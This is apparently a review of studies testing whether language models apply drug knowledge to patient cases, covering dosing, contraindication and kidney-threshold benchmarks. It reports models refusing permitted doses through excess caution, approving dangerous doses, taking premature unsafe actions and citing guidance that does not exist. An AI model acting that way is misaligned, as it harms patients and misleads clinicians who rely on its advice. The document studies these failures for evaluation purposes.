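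Training can change this behaviour, but it can also introduce other errors. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. Training with the option raised accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was correct, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong. The model had learned, at least in part, to choose "none" more often.

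So Bedi and colleagues' test is weak evidence that models merely match patterns. But the mistake would still be dangerous in prescribing, because sometimes every proposed treatment is wrong. For the 80-year-old woman with recent heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a model that chose the better of the two enoxaparin doses would approve a drug she must not have.

All of these models are now old, and the reasoning models' results suggest that newer ones would lose less accuracy. In March 2026, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* recommended the same test as a next step for work on GPT-5. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a different test in *From Small to Large*, giving 12 models 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks with the answer options removed. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average accuracy dropped from 82.3% with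 the options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options, but every model lost at least about 24 percentage points.

Recent models score much lower without the answer options, although the questions are probably part of the reason. A question about the best next step can have several defensible answers once the options are removed, and the grading accepted only the one in the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal also did not test people without the options.

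Their study also contains good evidence that models don't simply memorize exams. When they showed models only the options and asked for the missing question, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen some in training. But every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct. With the options present, accuracy on those questions was on average only 7.4 points lower than on the others. A model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of these scores.

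### When the drug has another name

A patient's order might list enoxaparin while the box in her fridge is labeled Lovenox, a brand name for the same drug. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues replaced generic names with brand names in about 700 exam questions. Physicians checked that the correct answers had not changed. Accuracy dropped by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet when asked directly, the larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time. They could state that two names meant the same drug, but they did not always use that knowledge when answering the exam questions.

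This is a clear but fairly small gap between recall and application. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the original questions, but their data don't fit this well. They found that 99% of MedQA's test questions overlapped with a large public collection of training text, compared with 34% of the questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exams. Yet changing the drug names lowered scores more on MedMCQA. A simpler explanation is that models handle brand names less well because those names appear less often in training text.

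The same group then tested cancer drugs in *Reliability of large language model knowledge* (2024). GPT-4o matched about 95% to 97% of brand and generic names correctly, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o all got less than 26% of questions about drug interactions right. The team built these questions from a database, and guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the low scores may reflect questions without one clear answer rather than a failure to apply knowledge. Using a brand name instead of a generic one made no significant difference.

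*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of models' apparent knowledge of drugs comes from the drugs' names. The researchers joined meaningless syllables to real drug-name endings to make names such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of penicillin-type antibiotics. They then asked ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, about these invented drugs. The models could answer that no such drug existed, but they chose the description suggested by the ending more often than they did for wholly invented words. In this multiple-choice test, larger models relied on the ending more than small ones did. Asking models to reason step by step generally made them more cautious.

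A pharmacist would also guess that dimicillin was an antibiotic, but she would look it up before dispensing it. Guessing from a drug's name becomes a problem when a model does it instead of using facts about a real drug. When Mo and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, about antazoline, it described how naphazoline works, which is a different drug used in eye drops whose name has a similar ending.

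The team also replaced parts of 653 real drug names with nonsense to see which parts affected the model's answers. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), a summary from Olmo's developer, the model appeared to base its answers on the name's ending for 12% to 18% of the drugs. For another 51% to 59%, it answered almost the same way about the real name as about a made-up one. Mo and colleagues could run this analysis only on small models whose internal probabilities they could read, and larger models probably know many more drugs individually.

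Still, the work shows how a model could do well on side effects without knowing enough to choose a dose. Drugs of the same class often share side effects, so the ending of a drug's name may be enough to produce a good list. The ending *-parin* would even help a model recognize enoxaparin as a heparin and apply the contraindication, but it would not supply the dose. Dalteparin is also a heparin that causes bleeding and can lower platelets, but prescribers order it in units and enoxaparin in milligrams.

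### How much recall is still worth

Without the drug label in front of it, a model can't apply a kidney threshold it can't recall. Poor recall is therefore a good reason to reject a model that has to work from memory, though retrieval can supply some missing facts. Good recall is a much weaker reason to trust a model, because one that recalls the threshold may still fail to check the patient's kidney function or use the wrong estimate of it.

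They can also argue that recall and application improve together. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results for 14 models support this. The correlation between scores on MedMCQA, which mostly asks for single facts, and MedQA, which describes patients, is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's medical licensing exam, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93.2% of the difficult questions right. *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* found no significant difference between theoretical and clinical questions on an endocrinology exam, although 119 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

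When nothing else is known, it is reasonable to prefer a model with better recall, but better recall doesn't always come with better answers about patient cases. On MedMCQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 5.6 points lower than MedGemma 27B, a model specialized in medicine, but the two scored nearly the same on MedQA's patient cases.

A correlation can help rank models without showing whether any of them is safe. If every model had scored 20 points lower on the patient cases, the correlation would still be 0.92.

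Exams are imperfect for people too. This is a fair objection to Mancoridis and colleagues' idealized picture, in which anyone who passes the right exam must understand the subject, but it does not make recall better evidence of safe prescribing. Regulators usually require new pharmacists to complete supervised practice as well as exams, because passing an exam is not enough. A model that has only shown it can list side effects has done less than those pharmacists. The closest equivalent to supervised practice would be to give the model patients' records and proposed orders, and count the dangerous orders it approves.

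## Tests of whether models apply drug facts to a patient

The most direct way to test for a gap between recall and application is to question the same model twice about the same drug. A tester could ask how low creatinine clearance must be before the dose of enoxaparin changes. In a new conversation, the tester would then give the model the 80-year-old woman's record with an order for 50 mg twice a day and ask whether the order is acceptable.

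After asking many such pairs of questions, the tester could count how often the model stated a rule correctly but made the wrong decision for the patient. The average scores for the two kinds of question don't give that count. For example, a model might state 90 of 100 rules correctly and make the right decision for 90 of 100 patients. If its ten wrong decisions involve the ten rules it didn't know, it correctly applied every rule it knew. If they all involve rules it stated correctly, it misapplied one in nine of those rules.

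A good test would also include patients who fall just outside each rule, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing every order. Pharmacists should also take the test, for comparison. Published tests tend to do only some of these things.

### Exams compared with clinical tasks

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of medical knowledge with practice. It covers 39 benchmarks found in a search up to August 2025, of which 21 test knowledge, 15 test practice and three test both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. On safety tasks, such as recognizing contraindications, scores ranged from 40% to 50%. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to whether a model is ready for clinical work.

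It's impossible to tell from these ranges how much of the drop in scores comes from having to apply knowledge, because the tests also differ in format, difficulty and marking, and were given to different models. MedQA is multiple choice, while DiagnosisArena requires a diagnosis of difficult cases from medical journals, with no options to choose from. OpenAI's o3-mini got 45.8% of those cases right, but practising doctors averaged 20%, so a low practice score doesn't necessarily mean that a model did worse than a doctor. The 60% that OpenAI's o3 scored on HealthBench is the share of marks it earned on a grading scheme, not the share of correct answers. Claude 3.5 got the best practice score, 69.7%, for carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital record system.

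The ranges don't match the review's detailed figures very well either. In those figures, GPT-4 scored 78.6% on MedQA and 72.4% on MedMCQA, both below the stated range for knowledge tests. The safety range comes from a single benchmark, on which six models averaged 54.7% and a specialized medical model, MedGPT, reached 91.2%. Gong and colleagues say they have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks.

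They also found that only three of the knowledge benchmarks had any questions to which "insufficient information" was a valid answer, so most of these exams don't test whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks information.

### Different questions about the same drugs

Holding the drugs and the models constant removes some of these problems. Kudaş (2026) did this in *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?* with five drugs that stop the immune system from attacking a transplanted kidney. Too little of such a drug can cause the body to reject the kidney, and too much of one like tacrolimus can poison it. In November 2025, Kudaş asked GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, and unspecified versions of Gemini and Claude 150 questions. Two pharmacists and a transplant doctor marked the answers without knowing which model had written them.

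Across the four models combined, 95% of the answers about how the drugs work were correct and specific enough to act on, compared with 87% for interactions, 84% for dosing and 85% for toxicity. Most of the other answers were too vague to use, such as advice to "monitor levels" without saying whether they would rise or fall. Outright errors made up 1.3% of GPT-5.1's answers and 4.7% of GPT-4.1's and Claude's. Some of these errors reversed an interaction, stating that a drug lowers the level of tacrolimus in the blood when it actually raises it.

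The drop from 95% to 84% shows that models get exact facts wrong more often than explanations. It doesn't show whether they can dose a drug for a patient, because none of the questions had a patient in it. A typical dosing question asked for the target blood level of tacrolimus more than six months after a transplant, which only tests recall of an exact fact. Side effects were no easier than doses. GPT-5.1 got 83.8% of the toxicity questions right and 89.2% of the dosing questions, though with 37 questions on each topic the difference is only two answers.

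The study is weak evidence in any case. Its scores by topic don't add up to its overall scores. For GPT-5.1, the topic scores total 135 correct answers, but the overall score is 137. The paper also calls GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 "simulated next-generation models", so it is unclear what Kudaş tested.

Recall of contraindications may be separate from recall of other drug facts. In *LABEL* (November 2026), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. Each question named a drug and five diseases, and the model had to pick either the disease the drug treats or the one that rules it out. From the smallest version to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications but by only 5.0 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to the 20% that guessing would give.

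Rayeed and colleagues took the option with the highest model probability as the answer, without letting the model reason first. Even the largest version is small by current standards, and stronger models probably know many more contraindications. Still, the result is a reason not to treat recall as one ability, because these models learned what drugs are for without learning much about who must not take them.

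### The same rule with one detail changed

MedPIC-Bench comes closest to the ideal test because it keeps the rule the same and changes the patient. Hou, Liu and colleagues introduced it in August 2026 in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They wrote 467 multiple-choice questions from published prescribing rules, including the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that are risky for older adults. In 284 questions, the model receives one fixed case and has to follow the rule. The other 183 change a detail that decides whether a rule applies, such as age, kidney function or pregnancy. These include 89 linked pairs, and the model receives the two cases in each pair separately.

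One rule calls for a lower dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. A test question describes a 73-year-old man with back pain and a clearance of 52 mL/min, and asks which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. The correct answer is that none does. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted his clearance and correctly concluded that no drug on the list needed a reduction. It then reasoned that tramadol can build up when the kidneys are weak, and chose tramadol.

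All 28 models did worse on the changed cases than on the fixed ones, and the average fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. These are the results for five of the best-known models:

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Pairs with both patients right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
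| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 44.8% | 20.2% |

The last column best measures whether a model applies drug facts to a patient. A model that always or never warns about tramadol will get one patient in the pair right. Only a model that uses the man's clearance can be relied on to get both right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 28 models, failed just over half of the pairs.

Most models had more trouble dropping a warning than giving one. They scored an average of 57.7% when a changed detail made a rule apply and 37.1% when it made the rule stop applying. In 85.6% of the wrong answers in the second case, the model still mentioned the changed detail.

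An unnecessary warning is usually less dangerous than a false approval. It can still leave a man with back pain on too little tramadol, and doctors who see many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore the valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not share this bias. It got 77.9% of the questions right when the rule no longer applied and 74.6% when it did, so it has no general tendency towards caution that would make its remaining mistakes safer.

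Performance depended heavily on the kind of detail that decided the answer. Models averaged 84.5% on changed cases where the detail was pregnancy, which one word in the record can show and which is a well-known contraindication. They averaged 51.5% when it was a kidney or dose threshold and 30.0% when it was another medical condition, such as the 80-year-old's reaction to heparin.

Part of the drop probably comes from the form of the questions. When a rule stops applying, the right answer often becomes "None of the above", as it does for the man with back pain. Tam and colleagues showed that this change alone lowers scores. Hou and colleagues also gave no credit for a partly correct set of options, and they did not report how pharmacists would score.

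More importantly, they never asked the models to state the rules. Lingshu-32B may have learned that patients with weak kidneys need less tramadol, but not that the cut-off is 30. If so, its error is weaker evidence that models fail to apply facts they have learned.

### Another dose of paracetamol

Non-prescription painkillers make a simpler test because the package gives the limits in numbers. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built DoseBench, a benchmark of 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) and ibuprofen (Advil). They took 145 questions from Reddit and 77 from existing collections, and wrote eight themselves. Two people labelled every question using US package instructions and agreed on 222 of them. In the final set, 74 of the proposed doses are allowed and 114 are forbidden. The other 42 questions can't be settled, mostly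 because information is missing, such as the time of the last dose.

The rules limit each dose, the time between doses and the total over 24 hours. Extra Strength Tylenol, for instance, allows 1,000 mg every six hours and no more than 3,000 mg a day. A dose has to pass every limit, and that is where GPT-4o-mini went wrong with a Reddit question about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day:

- daily total: 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 mg, which is within the general maximum of 4,000 mg
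- single dose: 2,000 mg, which is twice the limit of 1,000 mg

The model checked only the daily total and approved the plan. The fact it recalled about paracetamol was correct, and so was its arithmetic. If the tablets were Extra Strength Tylenol, the plan would also exceed the daily limit.

In 2026, Kousar and colleagues asked eight models each question five times and used each model's most common answer. The table shows each model's overall accuracy and the share of the 114 forbidden doses it approved, both without extra help. The last two columns show that share when the team supplied the dosing rules and when it supplied a checklist instead. In the open models' names, 7B means seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

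| Model | Accuracy | Forbidden doses approved | With dosing rules | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 14.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
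| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 5.3% |

The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering no to every question would have scored 49.6%. The share of forbidden doses they approved varied far more, from 14.0% to 60.5%. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 16 of the forbidden doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 55.

Supplying the rules raised accuracy for all eight models, and GPT-5.6-terra went from 54.8% to 67.0%. But false approvals fell for only three models and rose for three others. GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 forbidden doses both with and without the rules. This suggests that forgetting the limits was not the only cause of mistakes, because models given the rules had little left to recall. The rules also made most models more likely to answer when they should have asked for more information. The share of questions that can't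 be settled that GPT-5.4-mini recognized as such fell from 69.0% to 33.3%.

The checklist required models to check the drug's strength, the earlier doses, the time since the last dose, the 24-hour total and whether anything important was missing. With it, all eight models approved fewer forbidden doses and recognized more of the unanswerable questions. Much of this change came from greater caution overall. GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the 114 forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, lower than if it had approved every dose. Combining the rules and the checklist worked better for GPT-5.6-terra, which reached 62.2% accuracy and approved 14 forbidden doses.

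These are poor results for a task that looks easy, but most of the models were small. The five open models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Two of OpenAI's three are "mini" versions of larger models, so the third, GPT-5.6-terra, best represents the models people use now. Larger models did not always do better, since Qwen2.5-32B approved more forbidden doses than Qwen2.5-14B.

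The answer key is also stricter than medical practice. The package rules forbid a single 600 mg dose of ibuprofen, although doctors prescribe it, so a model that approved this dose would be counted as making a false approval without necessarily putting anyone in danger. This does not excuse approving the 2,000 mg of paracetamol. Kousar and colleagues did not test people, and the models could not ask a question before choosing an answer.

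Some of the difficulty is in understanding what people write. The team wrote a simple program that picked out drugs, doses and times and applied the package rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got about a third of those right. The models could respond to all 230, but they sounded nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

### Patients near a kidney threshold

A tidier test with stronger models gave much better results. Yeh, Lin and colleagues invented 100 patients with chronic kidney disease for *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (2026). On May 3, 2026, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older DeepSeek R1 which kidney-protecting drugs each patient should have been taking but wasn't. Each model answered every case three times, for a total of 1,200 answers.

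The instructions stated the thresholds for two kinds of drug, SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone. For example, a patient qualified for finerenone only with an eGFR of at least 25 and a blood potassium of no more than 4.8. All four models found between 97% and 100% of the missing prescriptions for these drugs. They also found every missing finerenone prescription for patients whose potassium was close to the limit, between 4.6 and 4.8.

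The third kind was renin–angiotensin inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs that includes the ACE inhibitors. When the eGFR was 15 or more, the models found 93% to 100% of the omissions. Below 15, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the drug for 17 of 20 patients, GPT-5.4 for 11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for two each.

Yeh and colleagues had decided that these patients should start the drug but left that decision out of the instructions, so the apparent collapse at the threshold doesn't mean the models broke a rule they had been given. The guideline the study used, from the international kidney organization KDIGO, recommends starting the drug only at an eGFR of 15 or more. All 48 times a model withheld the drug, it gave a reason. GPT-5.4 recommended it for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were. Its reason for withholding it was that protecting the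 kidneys is no longer the main aim once a patient is on dialysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 also withheld it from most of the patients not on dialysis, citing the risk of high potassium or sudden kidney injury.

Yeh and colleagues say that a low score here is not evidence of a less safe model. When they left out the 20 disputed cases, every model found at least 96.5% of the missing drugs. The disagreement still matters to patients, because a hospital using GPT-5.4 and one using Gemini 3.1 Pro would usually get opposite advice about the same person with an eGFR of 12. An overall score wouldn't show this. Models can also give false reasons for their advice. DeepSeek R1 got some pharmacology wrong in 18 of the 100 cases and twice credited KDIGO with advice that the guideline doesn't contain, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors.

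This is probably the best result of the group for supporters of current models. Models from four companies applied explicit numerical rules to individual patients almost without fail. But they had a lot of help, because the instructions named the kinds of drug to look for, and each case listed the laboratory results, medicines and allergies in the same order, unlike the records in the study of NHS medication reviews. The models were also looking for drugs to add, so they had few chances to approve a dangerous order. Of the 25 patients who needed no additional drug, DeepSeek R1 proposed one for three, GPT-5.4 for two, Grok 4.1 Fast for one and Gemini 3.1 Pro for none.

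The models in DoseBench were also given the rules, but they did far worse. They were mostly weaker models, and the questions came from members of the public who described their doses in their own way. A model also had to apply several limits at once and work out how much someone had taken over a day. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

### Older and newer models

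Tests of older models gave worse results. In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,443 consultations in which the patient's history or other medicines ruled out an otherwise suitable drug. The model chose among that drug, a safe one and an irrelevant one. DeepSeek-R1 did best, choosing correctly in 59.3% of contraindication cases and 38.1% of interaction cases. GPT-4 scored 42.9% and 30.4%, and guessing would give 33%.

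GPT-4 scored below guessing, which suggests that something drew it towards a wrong answer, probably the dangerous drug, because that drug did treat the patient's complaint. Errors in the answer key may also have lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their database didn't list the same risk for it, and they used GPT-4 to screen the cases for quality.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026), a study from Leipzig, tested four chatbots in October 2024 on the discharge medicines of 100 real patients from a geriatric hospital. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite (a research tool) were asked whether the doses suited each patient's kidneys. Testing in two languages and two rounds produced 1,600 answers.

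Answer quality fell as kidney function got worse. The correlation was weak for ChatGPT (0.22) and somewhat stronger for Copilot (0.26) and Scite (0.36). Ratings of possible harm were more strongly correlated with kidney function, at 0.40 to 0.48 for the same three chatbots, although the average harm was mild even for the patients with the worst kidney function.

Doing worse when patients have weak kidneys is a serious problem for a dosing tool, because these patients most need a changed dose. But the problem may not be specific to chatbots. "No change" is usually the right answer when the kidneys work well, and any adviser will make more mistakes where there is more to change. Only eight of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function, and none had kidney failure. The quality score also gave marks for references and completeness, so a lower score doesn't always mean a wrong dose.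 The questions left out body weight and the reason for each drug, which are needed to settle some doses.

Errors appear in similar places across these studies, despite their different ages and designs. Models do best when they are given the rule and the patient's details are clearly set out, as in the study by Yeh and colleagues. They do worse when they have to supply the exact boundary of a rule themselves or when the patient's details arrive in ordinary, incomplete language. Models can therefore state more than they reliably apply to a patient, but the size of this gap is unknown because none of these studies tested both recall and application of the same rules. A single correct answer is also not enough to show that a model is reliable. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues gave the same free chatbot the same patient more than once and got widely different antibiotic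 doses (*User Beware*, 2026).

Newer models are generally better at applying drug facts to a patient, though not every new version improves. On MedPIC-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many pairs as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score fell by about 20% when the cases changed, compared with 26% for the older model. However, GPT-5.2 solved fewer pairs than the earlier GPT-5.

On DoseBench, newer models approved fewer of the forbidden doses but correctly refused about the same share. GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%, GPT-5.4-mini 22.8% and GPT-5.6-terra 14.9%, while their correct refusals were 49.1%, 50.0% and 48.2%. The newer models more often answered that they couldn't tell, even though the question contained enough information to say no. That is much safer than approving an overdose, and in a real conversation it might lead to a useful question. But it also affected people whose dose was fine.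 GPT-4o-mini approved 87.8% of the permitted doses, and GPT-5.6-terra approved 51.4%.

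## Whether errors come from missing facts or from misuse of facts

A model may approve a wrong dose because it lacks the relevant rule or because it misapplies it. Preventing the error requires knowing which. Software can supply a missing rule by fetching the drug label, but a model that misapplies the rules it already has may well misapply the fetched ones too.

Two groups of researchers have reached nearly opposite conclusions. One gave a model the records of real NHS patients and concluded that it usually had enough knowledge of the drugs but failed to apply it to the patient. The other, Rayeed and colleagues, found that larger Qwen2.5 models were hardly better than smaller ones at recognizing contraindications, and concluded that models make safety errors because their training text leaves out safety facts.

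### Medication reviews for 277 NHS patients

The NHS researchers chose 300 patients from the electronic records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The records of 100 matched a known prescribing hazard, such as a beta-blocker prescribed to someone with asthma. Another 100 were equally complex patients without a match, and they picked the last 100 at random from the patients without a match. The researchers dropped 23 of the 300, mostly because of poor data.

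They then asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to review each remaining patient's medications. It had one attempt and no reference sources. One clinician read each review and marked the problems it named and the actions it proposed.

The model was excellent at noticing that something was wrong and much worse at deciding what to do about it:

- The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model had flagged all 206.
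- In 121 of them, it had identified every problem correctly.
- In 71 of those 121, it had also proposed a correct intervention.

The clinician found no such problem in the other 71 patients, and the model correctly cleared 59 of them. Adding these to the 71 correct interventions gives 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%. The model raised an alarm for every patient who had a problem, so counting only alarms would have given it a perfect score on those patients.

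The researchers attributed 25 of 178 failures to wrong facts about drugs or guidelines and the other 153, about six times as many, to context.

Overconfidence accounted for 51 failures, more than any other cause. In 42 of them, the model acted before it had enough information. One patient was taking methotrexate, which calms an overactive immune system, for a rheumatic disease, along with the anti-inflammatory painkiller naproxen. The model identified the interaction between the two drugs and recommended withholding the methotrexate. Withholding it could have brought the disease back, and only a specialist should have made that decision. In the other nine failures, the model missed a particular hazard, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that should accompany it.

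In 49 cases the model followed a guideline that did not suit the patient. In one, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure, coronary heart disease and chronic kidney disease had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and beta-blockers nine months earlier. The model treated each of these as an omission and recommended restarting them all. That might have been good advice for a younger patient, but it did not account for how much she could still benefit from treatment.

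Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British doctors prescribe. A 56-year-old woman had two prescriptions for ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, one for 2.5 mg and one for 1.25 mg. The model mistook the smaller one for an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping it. Her intended daily dose was 3.75 mg, and no single tablet contains that amount.

In 23 cases the model chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way of reaching it. It recommended that a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment stop amitriptyline immediately, although patients need to stop it gradually. For a severely obese woman, it recommended stopping her contraceptive pill before discussing another method, which would have left her without contraception in between.

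The 25 factual failures included false claims about Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, which is a drug for angina. One of the model's reviews implied that it contained clopidogrel, another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and a third that it was an opioid. For 11 patients, the model correctly identified that a guideline set a threshold but used a value that contradicted UK guidance.

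The researchers judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. They considered one failure potentially severe and none likely to cause death. They note that routine reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances to do serious harm than emergency prescribing does.

The one potentially severe failure began with a correct fact. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, a heart drug. The model identified her heart failure as a contraindication, which would have earned full marks on a contraindications quiz, but it then recommended stopping verapamil immediately. She also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and was taking verapamil to control her heart rate. Before the drug was stopped, someone needed to establish this and plan a safer replacement with a specialist.

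### How much weight the six-to-one ratio can bear

The instructions probably caused some of the overconfidence. They required the model to propose specific actions, such as "Stop diltiazem", and did not count a referral or a general suggestion to review the medicines as an intervention. This was meant to stop the model from sending every patient to a doctor, but it also made it hard for the model to reply that it needed to speak to the rheumatologist. Besides the 42 premature actions, 12 of the 23 unsafe plans skipped a step to gather information. Excluding these 54 failures leaves 99 failures of context and 25 of fact, a ratio of about four to one.

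The ratio also depends on what counts as a fact. The researchers call the 30 misunderstandings of British prescribing a gap in the model's basic knowledge, because few documents explain these conventions. Counting those 30 as missing facts and leaving out the 54 failures that the instructions may have caused gives 69 failures of context to 55 of fact, a much lower ratio than six to one.

But not all 30 should be moved, because the instructions had covered one of these conventions. The model had been told that doctors often use duplicate prescriptions to reach a dose that is not available in a single one, but it still recommended stopping the 1.25 mg of ramipril. It had also been told that missing preventive drugs did not call for action in very frail patients, yet it recommended restarting them for the 80-year-old. These two cases are better evidence of misuse than the overall ratio, because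 the model had been given the relevant guidance.

Other failures occurred because the model lacked facts about the patient. The researchers could supply only coded entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. The records had no free-text notes and only part of the patients' hospital history. If a doctor had written down why the 80-year-old stopped her medicines, the model could not have read it. A drug label would not have helped either. The model should have abstained, but the instructions left little room for that.

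The clinician saw the model's review before judging the patient, which may have hidden gaps in the model's knowledge in particular. If the model did not know about a hazard and the clinician did not notice it either, nobody counted a failure. The researchers could partly check for this because they had used computer searches to find patients with known hazards. The clinician confirmed that the hazard needed action in 52 of these cases. The model flagged all 52 patients, but in nine of them, about one in six, it flagged the patient for some other reason and missed the known hazard.

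Results also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient and scored the results from 0 to 1, a patient's best and worst scores differed by 0.55 on average. The model repeated its decision 96.4% of the time when it had flagged a patient, but only 62.9% of the time when it had cleared one. This suggests that the model often had the knowledge it needed but used it inconsistently, although a model that lacks a fact can also guess differently each time.

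A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. On the same automated scoring, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459 and gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.196. MedGemma 27B, a version with extra medical training, scored 0.239, still well below gpt-oss-20b, a smaller general model. With more room to reason, gpt-oss-120b raised more false alarms and its score fell to 0.435.

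All four are open models that could be run inside a secure NHS system, and the researchers had less than a month to use the data. None was among the strongest models even then. So the study is good evidence that a fairly capable model can know a drug's hazards and still recommend the wrong action. It is much weaker evidence for any particular ratio of errors from misused facts to errors from missing facts, especially in the models of late 2026.

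### Safety facts that ordinary text leaves out

Rayeed and colleagues examined text that a model could have been trained on. For each of 574 drugs, they randomly picked three indications and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. They then searched for the name of each disease in the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Half of the abstracts came from searches for adverse effects and contraindications, so the method did not simply favour papers about treatment.

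They also searched the official US labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs. The table shows how often each source named the disease.

| Source | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Drug label, relevant section only | 19.1% | 2.6% |
| Drug label, all sections | 23.7% | 22.9% |

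The team expressed the difference as a ratio of odds, meaning the chance that a text names a fact divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Wikipedia and PubMed together:

- indications: 0.290 / 0.710 ≈ 0.41
- contraindications: 0.159 / 0.841 ≈ 0.19
- ratio: 0.41 / 0.19 ≈ 2.2

Widely used drugs have longer articles and more research papers, which could distort this comparison. The team therefore compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications, and the ratio was still 2.19. Across whole drug labels it was only 1.05, so the gap comes from ordinary writing about drugs, not from the facts themselves. Encyclopedia articles start with what a drug is for, and most clinical papers are about whether a treatment works.

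Models showed a similar gap. In the multiple-choice test, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 recognized about half of the indications but only about a quarter of the contraindications. The team then wrote harder questions, with closely related diseases as the wrong options and a choice of "Not enough information to tell". On these, OLMo-2-7B got 56.0% of indications and 33.0% of contraindications right, and Granite-3.1-8B got 58.7% and 12.8%.

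Granite's score of 12.8% is less alarming than it looks, because the model chose "Not enough information" for about two-thirds of the contraindication questions, so a doctor who asked it would often get no answer rather than a false one. OLMo-2-7B rarely chose that option and answered 64.0% of the questions wrongly.

The study's most useful evidence on missing facts comes from a test in which the team gave models a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed. If the passage named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Granite-3.1-8B. If the models had special difficulty understanding warnings, a written contraindication should have helped them less than a written indication, but it helped slightly more.

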